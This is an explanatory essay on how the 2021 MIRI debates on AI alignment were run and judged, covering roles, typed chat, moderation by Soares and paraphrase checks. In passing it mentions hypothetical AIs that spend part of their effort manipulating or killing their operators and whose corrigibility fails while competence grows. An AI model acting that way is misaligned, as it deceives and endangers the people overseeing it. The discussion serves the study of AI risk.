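# How participants and readers judged the format of the 2021 MIRI conversations

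## What the conversations were and how they were run

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of typed discussions about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, hosted them between September and November 2021 and published the chat logs, nearly unedited, over the following months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took part in almost every session. His main opponents were Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, three other AI risk researchers who were less pessimistic than he was.

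Others joined for a session or added comments. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Carl Shulman came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk, read along and commented, and Beth Barnes also contributed. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger were from MIRI. The series page, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists Shah at DeepMind, Christiano at ARC (the Alignment Research Center) and Ngo as "now at OpenAI".

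### The disagreement

Everyone in the channels took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. They disagreed about alignment, the problem of getting such a system to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky opened the first session, on 5 September 2021, by calling alignment "really actually quite extremely difficult". He said that some people seemed to disagree and that the issue ought to be resolved somehow, and he hoped it would be that day. The conversations continued into November.

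Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that aligning arbitrarily capable systems looked very hard. He was more hopeful because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work at some point, and because he thought the evidence of the previous decade suggested an easier problem. He did not claim to know a method that would succeed, and he described himself as uncertain about how hard the problem would be, over a broad range of possibilities. Yudkowsky had a definite view of why the usual proposals fail.

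The argument with Christiano was mostly about "takeoff", the speed at which AI would go from useful to world-changing. In its index of the series, MIRI attributes to Christiano the "soft takeoff" view that the essential technology already exists in systems such as GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and that more computing power will increase its impact gradually and predictably over decades. Yudkowsky held the "hard takeoff" view that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that its arrival would probably be a surprise, and that it would then very quickly become capable of saving or destroying the world. These summaries come from one party to the dispute, so they are useful for understanding the subject but are not a neutral statement of Christiano's position.

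### Three terms from the logs

A *crux* is a point that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. The word is common in the circles around MIRI, and the speakers used it often. About fifteen minutes into the first session, Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answered that this would already require extreme levels of alignment, and that anyone who could manage it would do better to use AI for something less dangerous first. "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end," Ngo wrote. If Yudkowsky was right, one of Ngo's reasons for optimism would be weaker.

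A *pivotal act* is Yudkowsky's term for an action large enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. He expected, at best, three months to two years in which only a few groups would have AGI, and he thought one of them would have to use it in that time to prevent all later groups from running a lethal version. His stock example was building tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the chips that AI systems run on. He used it to convey how powerful the act would have to be and how far outside acceptable politics it would fall. He did not propose doing it, and he said the act he actually had in mind was different and easier to align.

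In these debates, Yudkowsky used *consequentialism* to mean a property of a plan or system, that it steers events towards a particular outcome despite obstacles. In moral philosophy, the word means the view that consequences make actions right or wrong. On 8 September he gave the example of a person who manages to get food in quite different environments. Since the result stays the same when the starting conditions change, something in the person must be finding the actions that lead to food. Yudkowsky argued that any act large enough to be pivotal needs a powerful non-human process of this type, and that such a process is dangerous by default. Ngo doubted that the concept was much use for predicting what the AI in question would be like, and they spent much of their time discussing this one word.

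### Why MIRI tried it

MIRI had kept much of its work private for about three years. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) explained a decision to do "less default sharing" of its research. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described a "nondisclosure-by-default policy" for its research overall, under which results stayed internal unless there was a decision to release them. The policy did not forbid debate, but MIRI also cut back on it.

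When the first log appeared, a reader asked why nobody had held such a discussion sooner. The reply from MIRI's side was that the institute had prioritized persuading others in its early years, through long essays and a public debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, and that the disagreements had since shifted to other topics. From 2018 to 2020 MIRI "mostly disappeared" to do research. It kept up occasional conversations and emails, but leaders in effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good) were eager to spend far more time comparing views. MIRI declined because it thought it had already made the easy gains and that more would take a lot of focused effort.

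This explains the silence better than it explains the choice of chat logs. The same person was not sure why MIRI had never tried publishing chat logs before. Another commenter guessed that people dislike discussing certain details in public, and that MIRI had come to value open pessimism above that caution. The commenter also guessed that no one might have thought of publishing chat logs, because talking in person seemed much better even though it left no transcript.

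MIRI said it left the text rough to give "a relatively unfiltered snapshot" of debates about alignment. Yudkowsky called the format experimental. The timing may also have mattered. In another discussion from early September 2021, which MIRI published shortly before the series, Yudkowsky described the situation as "incredibly grim" and had no promising research idea that he expected to change it. He may therefore have given up less by spending several weeks in argument, though this is an inference from the dates and not a reason that MIRI gave.

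### From private channel to first draft

MIRI set up several private channels on Discord, a chat service, and invited the participants to join. Ngo and Yudkowsky had already corresponded by email. Soares moderated their sessions, steering the discussion without arguing a side. Invited spectators could read the messages live, and both debaters welcomed suggestions from them during breaks.

Ngo and Yudkowsky talked from 11:00 to 14:41 on 5 September, by the log's clock. They had agreed to pause after about 90 minutes, and the break lasted roughly half an hour. By the end it was half past eleven at night where Ngo was. They met again at 11:00 on 8 September and took their first break at 12:35. The sessions were long enough for several changes of subject, and they spent some of the time deciding what to discuss next.

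The logs are informal, but the participants knew at the time that they were writing for outsiders. During the first session Yudkowsky suggested keeping to one line of discussion "for publishability reasons". Later he declined to send Ngo some unpublished material he had been working on with Cotra, partly because other readers would then not be able to follow the conversation.

Between sessions, the participants continued the discussion in shared Google Docs. Ngo posted a summary of the first discussion on the morning of 8 September, and Yudkowsky and Tallinn commented on particular phrases. Other documents contained new arguments. On 25 September, Ngo set out his own case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* because he had "spent a lot of the debate poking Eliezer about his views" and now wanted to put forward positive beliefs.

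Christiano's part started differently, with Yudkowsky working through Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" on 14 September and typing his responses live. According to MIRI, the two then had a conversation. All the exchanges are listed below, with the dates from MIRI's index.

| Dates (2021) | Main participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | How difficult alignment is; pivotal acts |
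| 14 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Growth in AI capabilities; whether "consequentialism" helps prediction |
| 14–15 September | Christiano, Yudkowsky | "Takeoff Speeds" |
| 18–20 September | Soares, Tallinn, Yudkowsky | How an AGI might think |
| 20–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky; Shulman on 21–22 September | Pace of AI progress; concrete predictions |
| 23 September – 2 October | Open to all | Forecasting technology in general |
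| 25 September | Ngo, with comments from others | Ngo's own case, in a document |
| 4 October | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Scientific reasoning and pivotal acts |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; the evolution of human intelligence |
| 6–14 November | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why alignment might generalise less readily than capability |

Most of the discussion took place within a single month, and Yudkowsky was heavily involved throughout. On 14 September he both debated Ngo and responded to Christiano. He and Ngo ended their exchange on 4 October, with Soares still facilitating.

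The series includes two essays as well as chats. In October Yudkowsky wrote a fictional dialogue criticizing methods such as Cotra's "biological anchors", which forecasts when AGI will arrive by comparison with biology. Karnofsky replied on 23 December. His essay is a considered reply to a finished text, so it provides less evidence about live typed debate than Ngo's or Christiano's contributions.

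### Publication and the closing question session

MIRI began publishing the conversations in November 2021. *2021 MIRI Conversations* credits Bensinger with editing and posting the series, and Matthew Graves with helping on much of the formatting. Most of the posts went up in parallel on MIRI's blog, LessWrong (a forum for discussing reasoning and AI), the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum.

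The first post gave the editing rules. It said that, apart from edits made under those rules, readers would get a complete record of several Discord channels, along with the running summaries from Google Docs and the comments on them.

- The editors fixed typos and a handful of confusingly worded sentences, and added paragraph breaks, figures and links.
- They changed the order of some messages for clarity, marking these with extra timestamps, and merged logs where a conversation had moved between channels.
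- They removed the names of people who preferred not to be cited, and no other substantive content.

In a chat, two people can type at once, and a reply to one message often arrives after the next question. In the first session, a long answer by Yudkowsky, stamped 11:27 and 11:33, appears above a question that Ngo sent at 11:32. The reordering makes the exchange look like orderly turn-taking, and only the timestamps show the overlap. Readers therefore need to check the times before judging from the logs whether one speaker ignored the other.

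The dates of remarks about the format also matter. The first post opens with two comments that Yudkowsky added on 6 November, two months after the session they introduce. They contain his earliest published remarks on how the format had worked, and he made them after rereading the log. Asides about the format during the sessions are a different kind of evidence, because the speakers didn't yet know how the talks would turn out.

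MIRI also began publishing the logs before the last talks had ended. The final log, between Shah and Yudkowsky, includes emails and follow-ups as well as chat, and in a message of 25 November Bensinger passed on extracts from the public discussion of an earlier log. The late exchanges therefore had an audience that the September sessions did not. MIRI announced on 1 March 2022 that it had released the final posts the day before.

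The series closed with a public question session, or AMA ("ask me anything"), on LessWrong on Wednesday 2 March 2022. The organisers wrote in *AI views and disagreements AMA* that they wanted to help people digest the series and to follow up on threads of interest. They also took questions from people who had not read all of it. Participants spoke in a personal capacity. The discussion post, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, listed Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah as keen to receive questions, on that day or others. Questioners soon asked about how the speakers had argued as well as what they had argued about, so the AMA contains some of the most direct comments on the format.

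Participants and readers had four recurring complaints: the logs were too long, the two sides did not put in equal effort, there weren't enough good summaries, and the participants typed to one another instead of talking.

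## Deciding who states a position and who asks the questions

Yudkowsky was the first to point out a problem with roles. In a prefatory comment dated 6 November 2021, he wrote that he had come in with guesses about the main sticking point and how to address it, while Ngo had come in with questions. When he reread the log, he noticed that he looked evasive, as though he were missing the point of Ngo's questions. He thought he had eventually answered most of them, though sometimes not in the first part of the dialogue. He called the mismatch minor and accidental.

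He suggested that he and Ngo could both have stated their positions first "without question marks", or that he could have just answered Ngo's questions. He wrote that either "would have looked better", so he was thinking mainly about how the exchange reads. But the roles also affected whose views got examined, which was harder to fix.

### The opening of the first session

Two minutes into the session of 5 September, Ngo asked his first question, which was what types of AI Yudkowsky was thinking about when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky began by describing how he tends to argue. He wrote that people who think alignment shouldn't be that hard often have a particular procedure in mind and have overlooked a basic difficulty in one of its steps, so he might "poke around" for the step that the other person had missed. He then promised to try to answer the question directly.

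This way of arguing needs an opponent with a procedure, and Ngo replied that he had none he was confident in. At 11:09 Yudkowsky described the AI he had in mind, one that would carry out a pivotal act, but he did so while explaining why somebody has to carry one out, which makes the answer hard to find in his message.

Half an hour into the session, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky first explained how interested he would be in a pivotal act that needed only theorem-proving. He answered Ngo's question in the next paragraph, which he began with "Parenthetically", by writing that his model rules out very little.

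A mismatch of roles explains only part of this. Yudkowsky had been arguing that being good at science and being good at taking over the world have something deep in common, and that anyone who doesn't know what it is will overestimate how easily one comes without the other. Just after noon, Ngo suggested going into the details, which gave Yudkowsky an open invitation to state his position. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't had much luck explaining it before, which was why he kept pointing to a bias in Ngo's estimates that he thought Ngo could recognise without knowing the specifics. This was awkward for Ngo, because he could hardly assess the claim that he was missing something without hearing what it was.

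In MIRI's AMA the following March, the commenter Vaniver, who agreed with Yudkowsky on many points, expressed "mixed feelings" about Yudkowsky's habit of matching a person's statement to a pattern he knows and then responding to whatever generates that pattern in his own head. Sometimes the other person has a different reason for saying it. Yudkowsky's first reply to Ngo fits this description well.

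### Ngo's own case, twenty days later

Ngo's document of 25 September shifted attention from Yudkowsky's views to Ngo's own, but by then only one of their live sessions remained.

Ngo had already given parts of his view in the chats, usually to explain why he was asking his next question. In the document he connected them. He began by observing that systems far less general than people had expected had succeeded at chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding. He thought this would continue until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research. In his view, memorising patterns gradually turns into general intelligence, because a system that has to memorise enough patterns must start to understand them. He admitted that he had come to this position after the fact, because of the success of recent language models, and that his earlier view had been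 closer to Yudkowsky's.

Ngo then addressed the comparison with human evolution, which Yudkowsky's side relied on. Human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains, and the two lines separated fairly recently, so Ngo doubted that humans had acquired a radically new way of thinking. He proposed that chimpanzee intelligence had not been shaped for skills such as developing technology, because chimpanzees had no cumulative culture. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so he did not expect them to make a similar leap late in their development.

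He also wrote in the document that most of his probability of catastrophe came from AIs that learn mainly through open-ended reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error without a narrow task, and that he thought such AIs were a long way off. He expected governments and wider society to put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had put into fighting COVID. Shah noted in his November summary that the debate had not discussed coordination much, so the document covered a subject mostly missing from the chats.

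Once Ngo had written down his own views, other people could correct them. He had written that Yudkowsky seemed not to expect superhuman theorem-proving before AGI. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, before the world ends, but he objected to the idea that one could safely design nanomachinery. He had said something similar about a different conjecture on 5 September, in answer to Ngo's questions, and Ngo had evidently missed it. The misunderstanding lasted through twenty days of questioning and came to light when Ngo wrote a paragraph of his own views.

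Ngo had also described Yudkowsky as extrapolating from the gap between humans and chimpanzees without an account of the underlying mechanisms. Yudkowsky rejected this, and Ngo apologised for the inference. When Yudkowsky asked what Ngo meant by an "oracle" AI, Ngo rewrote the passage without the word.

The document also led Yudkowsky to make a modest change to one of his estimates on a side issue. He had dismissed Ngo's comparison between banning AI and banning chemical weapons as "politically crazy talk". Carl Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder, but pointed out that the most advanced chips all depend on a single supply chain. On 4 October Yudkowsky wrote that he had "updated somewhat". He now thought controlling AI chips might take international cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second.

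Vaniver still felt that Ngo had held back. In the AMA thread on MIRI's series, Vaniver described one exchange in which Yudkowsky seemed to be speaking from his *mainline*, the course of events he considered most likely, while Ngo seemed to be supplying optimism to balance the pessimism. Ngo answered that something similar happened with the roles reversed when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast the next decade of AI. Vaniver thought the cases were distinct, but agreed that Christiano had been willing to make specific forecasts and Yudkowsky had not. People in both camps were therefore reluctant to state a view, depending on the subject.

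### Who looks for the flaws

A complaint about effort lay behind the question of roles. Yudkowsky gave his version of it on 6 November, about five hours after writing the comment about roles. In MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the log of his discussion with Shah, he argued that optimists about AGI describe their plans so abstractly that the flaws never become visible. They can picture their AI handing over recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He wrote that MIRI was the only voice that gave concrete examples, and also by far the most pessimistic one.

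Shah didn't accept this as a description of himself. He said he had the same experience in reverse, since stories of doom seemed to him to lack detail about how anyone builds the superintelligence and why it ends up misaligned enough to kill everyone. He then gave three concrete uses of AI in alignment research. An AI assistant could label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it behave badly. Yudkowsky replied that he had thought of many such ideas himself and did not expect them to be enough. They still disagreed after Shah had given concrete plans, and Shah remarked that concreteness had turned out not to be the crux of their disagreement.

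In the AMA, Vaniver argued that people should do more to shoot down their own ideas "instead of pushing the work to Eliezer", and compared them to amateurs who invent their own encryption and ask an expert to find the hole. Shah objected that he does try to break his own proposals, and that he disagrees with Yudkowsky's diagnoses of the problems. He said he usually doesn't ask Yudkowsky because he doesn't expect a useful answer, and that previously he hadn't expected any answer. He thought the same was true of Christiano and Ngo.

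Vaniver then apologised for the framing and withdrew the suggestion that researchers ask Yudkowsky for criticism and agree with what he finds, but still thought he was right about many of the specific problems. Vaniver's example of people breaking their own proposals was the work of Christiano's Alignment Research Center on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. The logs don't show how much testing Shah or anyone else did in private, because they begin after that work is over. But Shah knew his own habits best, and Vaniver dropped the part of the charge about them.

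Vaniver and Shah then discussed whether an unfinished plan makes people too optimistic by default. If it does, optimists should have to spell out their plans first. Vaniver gave the example of a person who knows that half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd. If that person treats the two properties as independent and multiplies, they will estimate that 25% of numbers are both even and odd, when none are. Shah answered with numbers that are both even and divisible by four. Multiplying one half by one quarter gives 12.5%, but the true share is 25%. Ignoring how properties are related can therefore make an estimate too high or too low.

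Shah also gave an example from AI. People listed the abilities a program would need to win at the video game Dota, including long-range planning and teamwork, and thought it highly improbable that one algorithm would show them all. OpenAI then managed it with a fairly standard method. Vaniver was more worried about cases where someone searches for a solution and can freely combine desirable features until one seems to work. Shah agreed that such a search leads to systematic errors, but denied that he reasoned this way. His examples show that vagueness alone doesn't establish an optimistic bias, but they don't show that optimists are free of one. A worked-out example would help show that, and Soares requested one in the same thread.

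### What each remedy would have cost

Stating his positions first would have taken Ngo a few days. Beth Barnes commented on a draft of his document on 23 September, two days before he shared the finished version. An earlier version would probably have contained more wrong guesses, because Ngo built the document around the points where he thought he and Yudkowsky differed, and he had learned those points by asking questions. But Yudkowsky corrected the document's wrong guesses in the margins within hours.

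One reply in the AMA thread on MIRI's series warned that stating a position early can be counterproductive for someone whose beliefs change from day to day. Someone who sees ten quite different futures, each with a probability of about 10%, would have to choose arbitrarily which one to present as the main story. This applies to Ngo to some extent, but he still stated a view in his document by giving reasons and rough comparisons instead of a single forecast.

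An opening statement from Yudkowsky would have had greater drawbacks. He wrote on 6 November that everyone arrives with different sticking points and that his side of the conversation "changes drastically" to suit them. A statement written before he heard from Ngo would have been another general essay, and MIRI had already published plenty of those. He also deliberately withheld part of his case. In his comments on Ngo's document, he explained that he would not publish a convincing and correct list of what AGI needs beyond systems like GPT-3, since doing so would not make the world better off. His opening statement would therefore have lacked detail where Ngo most wanted it.

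The other remedy, in which Yudkowsky only answers questions, would have made the early log easier to follow. It would also have kept the attention on Yudkowsky's views, because he would not have been testing Ngo's.

On 6 November, Yudkowsky and Shah came close to a third arrangement, apparently without planning it. Shah asked for a story of how an AI comes to destroy the world, and Yudkowsky told one in pieces, waiting for a question after each. About twenty minutes later, Shah could see how the story led to catastrophe and knew which parts he didn't want to dispute. They then switched roles, and Yudkowsky asked Shah for an example of safe training, saying he could make one up himself but it might be faster if Shah did. Shah suggested an AI that drafts replies to emails and tweets, which users then rate. Ten minutes after asking, Yudkowsky had stated the claim they disagreed about. He expected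 the AI's competence to carry over from safe tasks to dangerous ones, but its corrigibility, roughly its willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, to fail.

Taking turns had almost no downside, and it let them examine both men's views in a single evening. But Shah had read the earlier debate and could ask about it, an advantage Ngo lacked. The exchange also didn't fully clarify the claim they had discussed. The next morning Shah mentioned that same claim as an example of something he wished were more concrete.

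## Holding the exchange in typed chat with a moderator

Shah and Yudkowsky could swap roles in a single evening because they were both online and answered each other within minutes. They could have done the same on a phone call. Exchanging essays would have been too slow for that, but it would have given each of them time to choose his words and left readers the exact text. Live typed chat has some of the advantages of both, but it is slower than talking, messages cross, and both people have to be awake and free at the same time. Ngo and Yudkowsky had all three problems in their second session, on 8 September 2021.

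### Exact words and crossed messages

The written record was useful to Ngo and Yudkowsky during their discussion on 14 September. Ngo took the word "miracle" to mean an event of negligible probability, and he couldn't recall Yudkowsky advising anyone to prepare for one. On a call they would have had to rely on memory, but Ngo searched the transcript and within five minutes pasted in a sentence from 8 September, in which Yudkowsky had written that people need to hold their minds open for a miracle they didn't expect. Ngo hadn't taken this as practical advice. Shortly afterwards he wrote that he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree", at least about AI cognition.

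Chat also let participants retract messages. At 14:41 on 8 September, Ngo sent a reply and then retracted it, and at 14:44 he made a different argument. Readers can still see the first reply, labelled as retracted.

The session was slow. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued for more than three and a half hours, not counting the lunch break. Near the end, Ngo asked what Yudkowsky meant by different parts of a mind's thoughts "working well together". Yudkowsky began his answer at 14:55 and wrote more than 500 words about trading apples for oranges, a cat crossing a room and the reliability of arithmetic. The next message came at 15:07, when Soares said they were pushing their luck on time. Yudkowsky could have given the same answer aloud in four or five minutes, and Ngo could have interrupted him.

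Some messages crossed, as they had on 5 September. At 14:45 Ngo asked how much it matters to Yudkowsky's view that an agent reasons explicitly about utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes. Yudkowsky answered at 14:47, and in the same minute Ngo replied to an earlier message, suggesting two pivotal acts that depend on governments. At 14:49 Yudkowsky rejected both suggestions while Ngo answered a message from ten minutes before. The editors later moved these four messages closer to the remarks they answer. During the session, the debaters kept track by pasting the old message above the new reply.

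A misread word caused more trouble than a crossed message did. At 11:55 on 14 September, Yudkowsky wrote that a concept such as honour might be something "you can see" as helping to steer towards a destination. He used "you" to mean an observer, but Ngo thought it meant the person who holds the concept, and objected that people often don't see their concepts that way. They then argued about how well people understand their own motives, and Yudkowsky became puzzled about why Ngo kept raising the subject. Ngo spotted the mistake at 12:07. Tone or gesture might have cleared it up sooner in a spoken conversation, but this is a guess, since people also misunderstand each other aloud.

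### Being online at the same time

At 12:28 on 8 September, Ngo agreed to a half-hour break for Yudkowsky's lunch and asked one more question, which was why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it puts out. Yudkowsky asked him to predict the answer. Ngo guessed that it would be about training, because an AI that people grade on its plans learns to write plans that get good grades, which may not be good plans. Soares suggested that this would make "a fine cliffhanger", and they stopped.

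After the break, Yudkowsky restated Ngo's guess in his own terms, then gave a different answer. He thought that a plan that reliably reaches a goal is consequentialist, whatever kind of system produces it. The break didn't harm the argument, because the question was still on the screen and the log now clearly showed what Ngo had expected Yudkowsky to say.

The late hour was a bigger problem, because Ngo was nine hours ahead of the log's clock and an 11:00 start was eight in the evening for him. At 14:35, after rewording a question that Yudkowsky couldn't make sense of, he apologised in case the new version was no better and said he was "getting a bit tired". He stayed until 15:28, almost half past midnight his time. He could still argue while tired, though. About a quarter of an hour after the apology, he accused Yudkowsky of deferring too much to "one very high-level abstraction", which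 Soares picked out as the best topic for the next session.

They had trouble arranging that session. Ngo was about to move one time zone further east and asked to start an hour earlier on Monday. This suited Soares, but Yudkowsky was trying not to eat before 12:30 and was expecting a minor medical procedure. They agreed that Yudkowsky would say on the day how he felt, and Ngo accepted that a later start would leave him "a bit less coherent". They ended up meeting on Tuesday at 11:00.

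### What the moderator did

Soares said at the start that he would mostly stay out of the way. He put most of his remarks in brackets, so that a debater could finish a thought before answering him, or ignore him. This is easier in a chat than on a call, where a moderator has to interrupt.

Soares made his first suggestion at 11:31 on 8 September, after the debaters had spent half an hour mostly discussing why consequentialism is hard to explain. Yudkowsky believed that people learn to recognise it only by working through exercises, and he didn't know which exercises to set. Ngo had offered to stop being sceptical for a while and try to learn. Soares proposed that, now that they had named the problem, they should have the actual debate and point the problem out whenever it came up. Both agreed, and three minutes later Yudkowsky asked Ngo for a specific question.

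Soares also helped Ngo put his points into words. In the afternoon they discussed an imaginary AI that only makes plans for hypothetical situations, and Ngo said he was having trouble describing why it might be safer. Soares wrote that some readers would object that this AI only describes plans, whereas the frightening kind carries them out. Ngo called this "a nice way of phrasing" one of his points. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real but thought one line of code could turn the first AI into the second.

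At 14:24 Ngo mentioned humans having to learn new goals in every generation, and Yudkowsky replied "Huh???" Within the minute, Soares connected the remark to the "genetic bottleneck", Ngo's point from 5 September that genes carry so little information that each person has to relearn what their parents knew. Ngo confirmed this was what he meant.

Soares worked for MIRI and shared much of Yudkowsky's view, as he made clear in his notes of 12 September, but he helped Ngo at least as much as Yudkowsky in these exchanges. He was useful because he knew both arguments well enough to see where Ngo and Yudkowsky had not answered each other's points, which someone who only kept time could not have done.

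Soares had less success in steering the debaters towards particular topics. Around noon on 14 September, about twenty minutes after he returned to the channel, they stopped to choose a topic. Ngo suggested geopolitics, Soares offered two other subjects, and Yudkowsky worried that the conversation had become too general and wanted specific ideas to refute. A reader who keeps a wiki page on the MIRI conversations said that this session jumps between a lot of topics, some of them about how to reason. Four days later Soares apologised for not having insisted on the more concrete discussion that Yudkowsky had requested. On 4 October he offered to "wield the concreteness-hammer" while Ngo described ways things could go right, but Ngo was cautious because his model included little about how governments and other groups would respond to AI.

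### A paraphrase check, step by step

In a paraphrase check, one side restates the other's argument until the other side accepts the restatement. Soares requested one on 8 September because of a message Ngo had sent at 13:41. Ngo had agreed that one can reason about extremely advanced AIs only from the work they do, not from how they do it. He wanted to talk about less advanced systems, and asked whether training could make an AI spend 99% of its time on its assigned problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan.

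At 13:43 Soares wrote that he doubted Yudkowsky was making a claim about the limit of advanced capabilities. He suspected a miscommunication and suggested that Ngo paraphrase the argument. He thought an answer to the 99% question might also help. Yudkowsky answered at 13:46 that an AI that designs nanotechnology and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

Ngo began his paraphrase in the same minute. In his version, people will build AIs that perform very difficult tasks by searching through many options for one that meets their criteria. Such an AI will need to search in a very general and flexible way, so confining the search to a particular region will be very difficult. Ngo felt this was "very generic" and said he would try to think of the more specific claims.

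At 13:54, Yudkowsky objected to Ngo's wording that such an AI "will need to be able to" search generally, replying that very little is necessary across all possible designs. His claim was about the first AGI people manage to build, which will probably work in whatever way is easiest to find. Ngo accepted the correction at once. Yudkowsky then gave the example of a system for driving red cars. He said someone could in principle build one that can't drive blue cars, but the first one that training produces will drive both.

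At 14:00 Soares thanked Ngo for the summary, said it seemed good, and added that he now thought the miscommunication he had feared hadn't happened. At 14:03 Ngo replied that he had never read Yudkowsky as talking explicitly about the limit. He said he had only thought Yudkowsky had much more advanced AIs in mind than Ngo did, and had phrased this badly.

The check took about twenty minutes. It ruled out one suspected misunderstanding and exposed a real difference between what an AI must be like and what it will be like by default. But Soares was the one who approved the paraphrase. Yudkowsky corrected a clause and never said whether he accepted the rest, and Ngo moved on to a new question before producing the more specific version. The correction wasn't entirely effective, since Yudkowsky had to make similar ones to the summary Ngo wrote two days later. Ngo had shown only that he could state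 the argument, and he and Yudkowsky still disagreed about the 99% question.

Soares was less satisfied after a few days. On 12 September he wrote that he wasn't convinced Ngo had understood several of Yudkowsky's points about consequentialism. Soares restated them at length and asked Ngo for another paraphrase.

At the end of the 8 September session, he said he would also like Yudkowsky to understand Ngo's criticism well enough to paraphrase it to Ngo's satisfaction. Yudkowsky made a short attempt on 14 September, suggesting that Ngo expected one particular miracle to do with consequentialism. Ngo called this "partially correct", but he had in mind a broad range of ways Yudkowsky might be wrong.

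When Ngo and Yudkowsky paused on 4 October, Soares again asked Ngo for a paraphrase, saying that Ngo seemed to have learned a couple of things about Yudkowsky's model. Ngo answered that he wasn't sure he had learned much about it in that round. Soares replied "Dang," and they went on without the paraphrase.

### The closing remarks of 8 September

Ngo said he now had "a much better outline" of Yudkowsky's views on consequentialism, though not "the actual details and texture". He also thanked Soares and called his interventions "well-timed and useful". When Yudkowsky asked what had seemed important or new enough to summarise for others, Ngo had no particular opinion. He planned to fill in a few people, mainly because he already talked to them regularly.

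Ngo then asked whether the discussion was getting across what Yudkowsky wanted to convey to the eventual readers. "I don't know if it's going to help," Yudkowsky wrote, but trying seemed better than continuing to say nothing. He was comparing the chat only with MIRI's silence, and he didn't say how it compared with a call or another essay.

At 16:11, after Ngo and Yudkowsky had stopped for the day, Soares wrote that the talks were meeting his goals quite well and had gone slightly better than he expected. He was pleased to see long-standing objections discussed openly, and he praised both debaters for their charity and curiosity. He also had a vague sense that Yudkowsky had not quite got some of his points across, and that some of Ngo's objections had not received a direct answer.

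He said he would really enjoy a "before and after" account from Ngo, comparing his earlier picture of Yudkowsky's views with his present one. This would have been better evidence than a general impression, because readers could have seen exactly what had changed. Ngo's summary of 10 September set out the arguments on both sides but didn't make that comparison.

All three were being polite at the end of a long day and knew that others would read what they wrote, so their specific reservations are more informative than their praise.

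### Whether to keep sensitive parts off the record

During these closing remarks, Ngo said he had avoided geopolitics because he felt less expert in it than in questions about cognition, and because he thought claims about it were more sensitive to make in public. Soares replied that he would be "quite happy" to remove sensitive sections from the record if that helped them converge. He admitted that effort on private discussion is worth less, since nobody else benefits from it.

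Yudkowsky was reluctant to delete any of the discussion because he thought the rest would then make less sense to readers. He preferred to "dance around things" where possible. Ngo and Soares both reacted with a thumbs-up, which decided the question. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky was wrong about the drawbacks, since Soares was prioritizing agreement between the two men in the channel and Yudkowsky was prioritizing the people who would read the log later.

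Avoiding sensitive topics made the debate less frank. On 14 September, Ngo asked how likely Yudkowsky thought it was that a miracle would save humanity. Yudkowsky said that he didn't find numbers helpful there and probably wouldn't publish one if he had it. Ngo asked him to "leak a bit of information", and learned only that the figure was below 10%. On 4 October, Ngo asked whether he would be comfortable discussing in public the mental steps needed to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky named a few, such as inventing new ways to represent a question, and said he hoped they would be useless to AI developers. He might have answered both questions more fully in private. Geopolitics didn't stay off limits, because Ngo himself proposed it as a topic on 14 September.

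### Typed or spoken

Neither debater compared typing with talking in the closing remarks, but later exchanges suggest that the participants found typing acceptable. Ngo and Yudkowsky held two more sessions in the same way, Shah and Yudkowsky combined live chat with emails and later follow-ups in November, and Soares went on to debate Karnofsky over Slack, another chat service. MIRI also offers audio versions of the published posts, but these are readings of the typed words and have none of the advantages of a live call.

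The participants would probably have understood each other faster on a call, since the twelve-minute answer and the misread "you" both came from typing. But Ngo's search for "miracle" and Yudkowsky's objection to a single clause both depended on having the exact words in front of them, which is a good reason to type a debate that the participants always meant to publish.

Jaan Tallinn, who read the sessions as an invited outsider, became more critical as they went on. Just after the first session, he thanked all three men, especially Ngo, and wrote that it was great to see Yudkowsky's model "being probed so intensively". He had learned a few new things, including the point about the genetic bottleneck. By 18 September, the debate branched in so many directions that he suspected it would need "a strong distillation step" before it was coherent enough to publish. He hadn't felt much progress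 on the nature of cognition and had ended up more confused, which he guessed was "a form of progress". He offered these notes as evidence of how the debate came across to a reader, and said he had very probably misunderstood some things.

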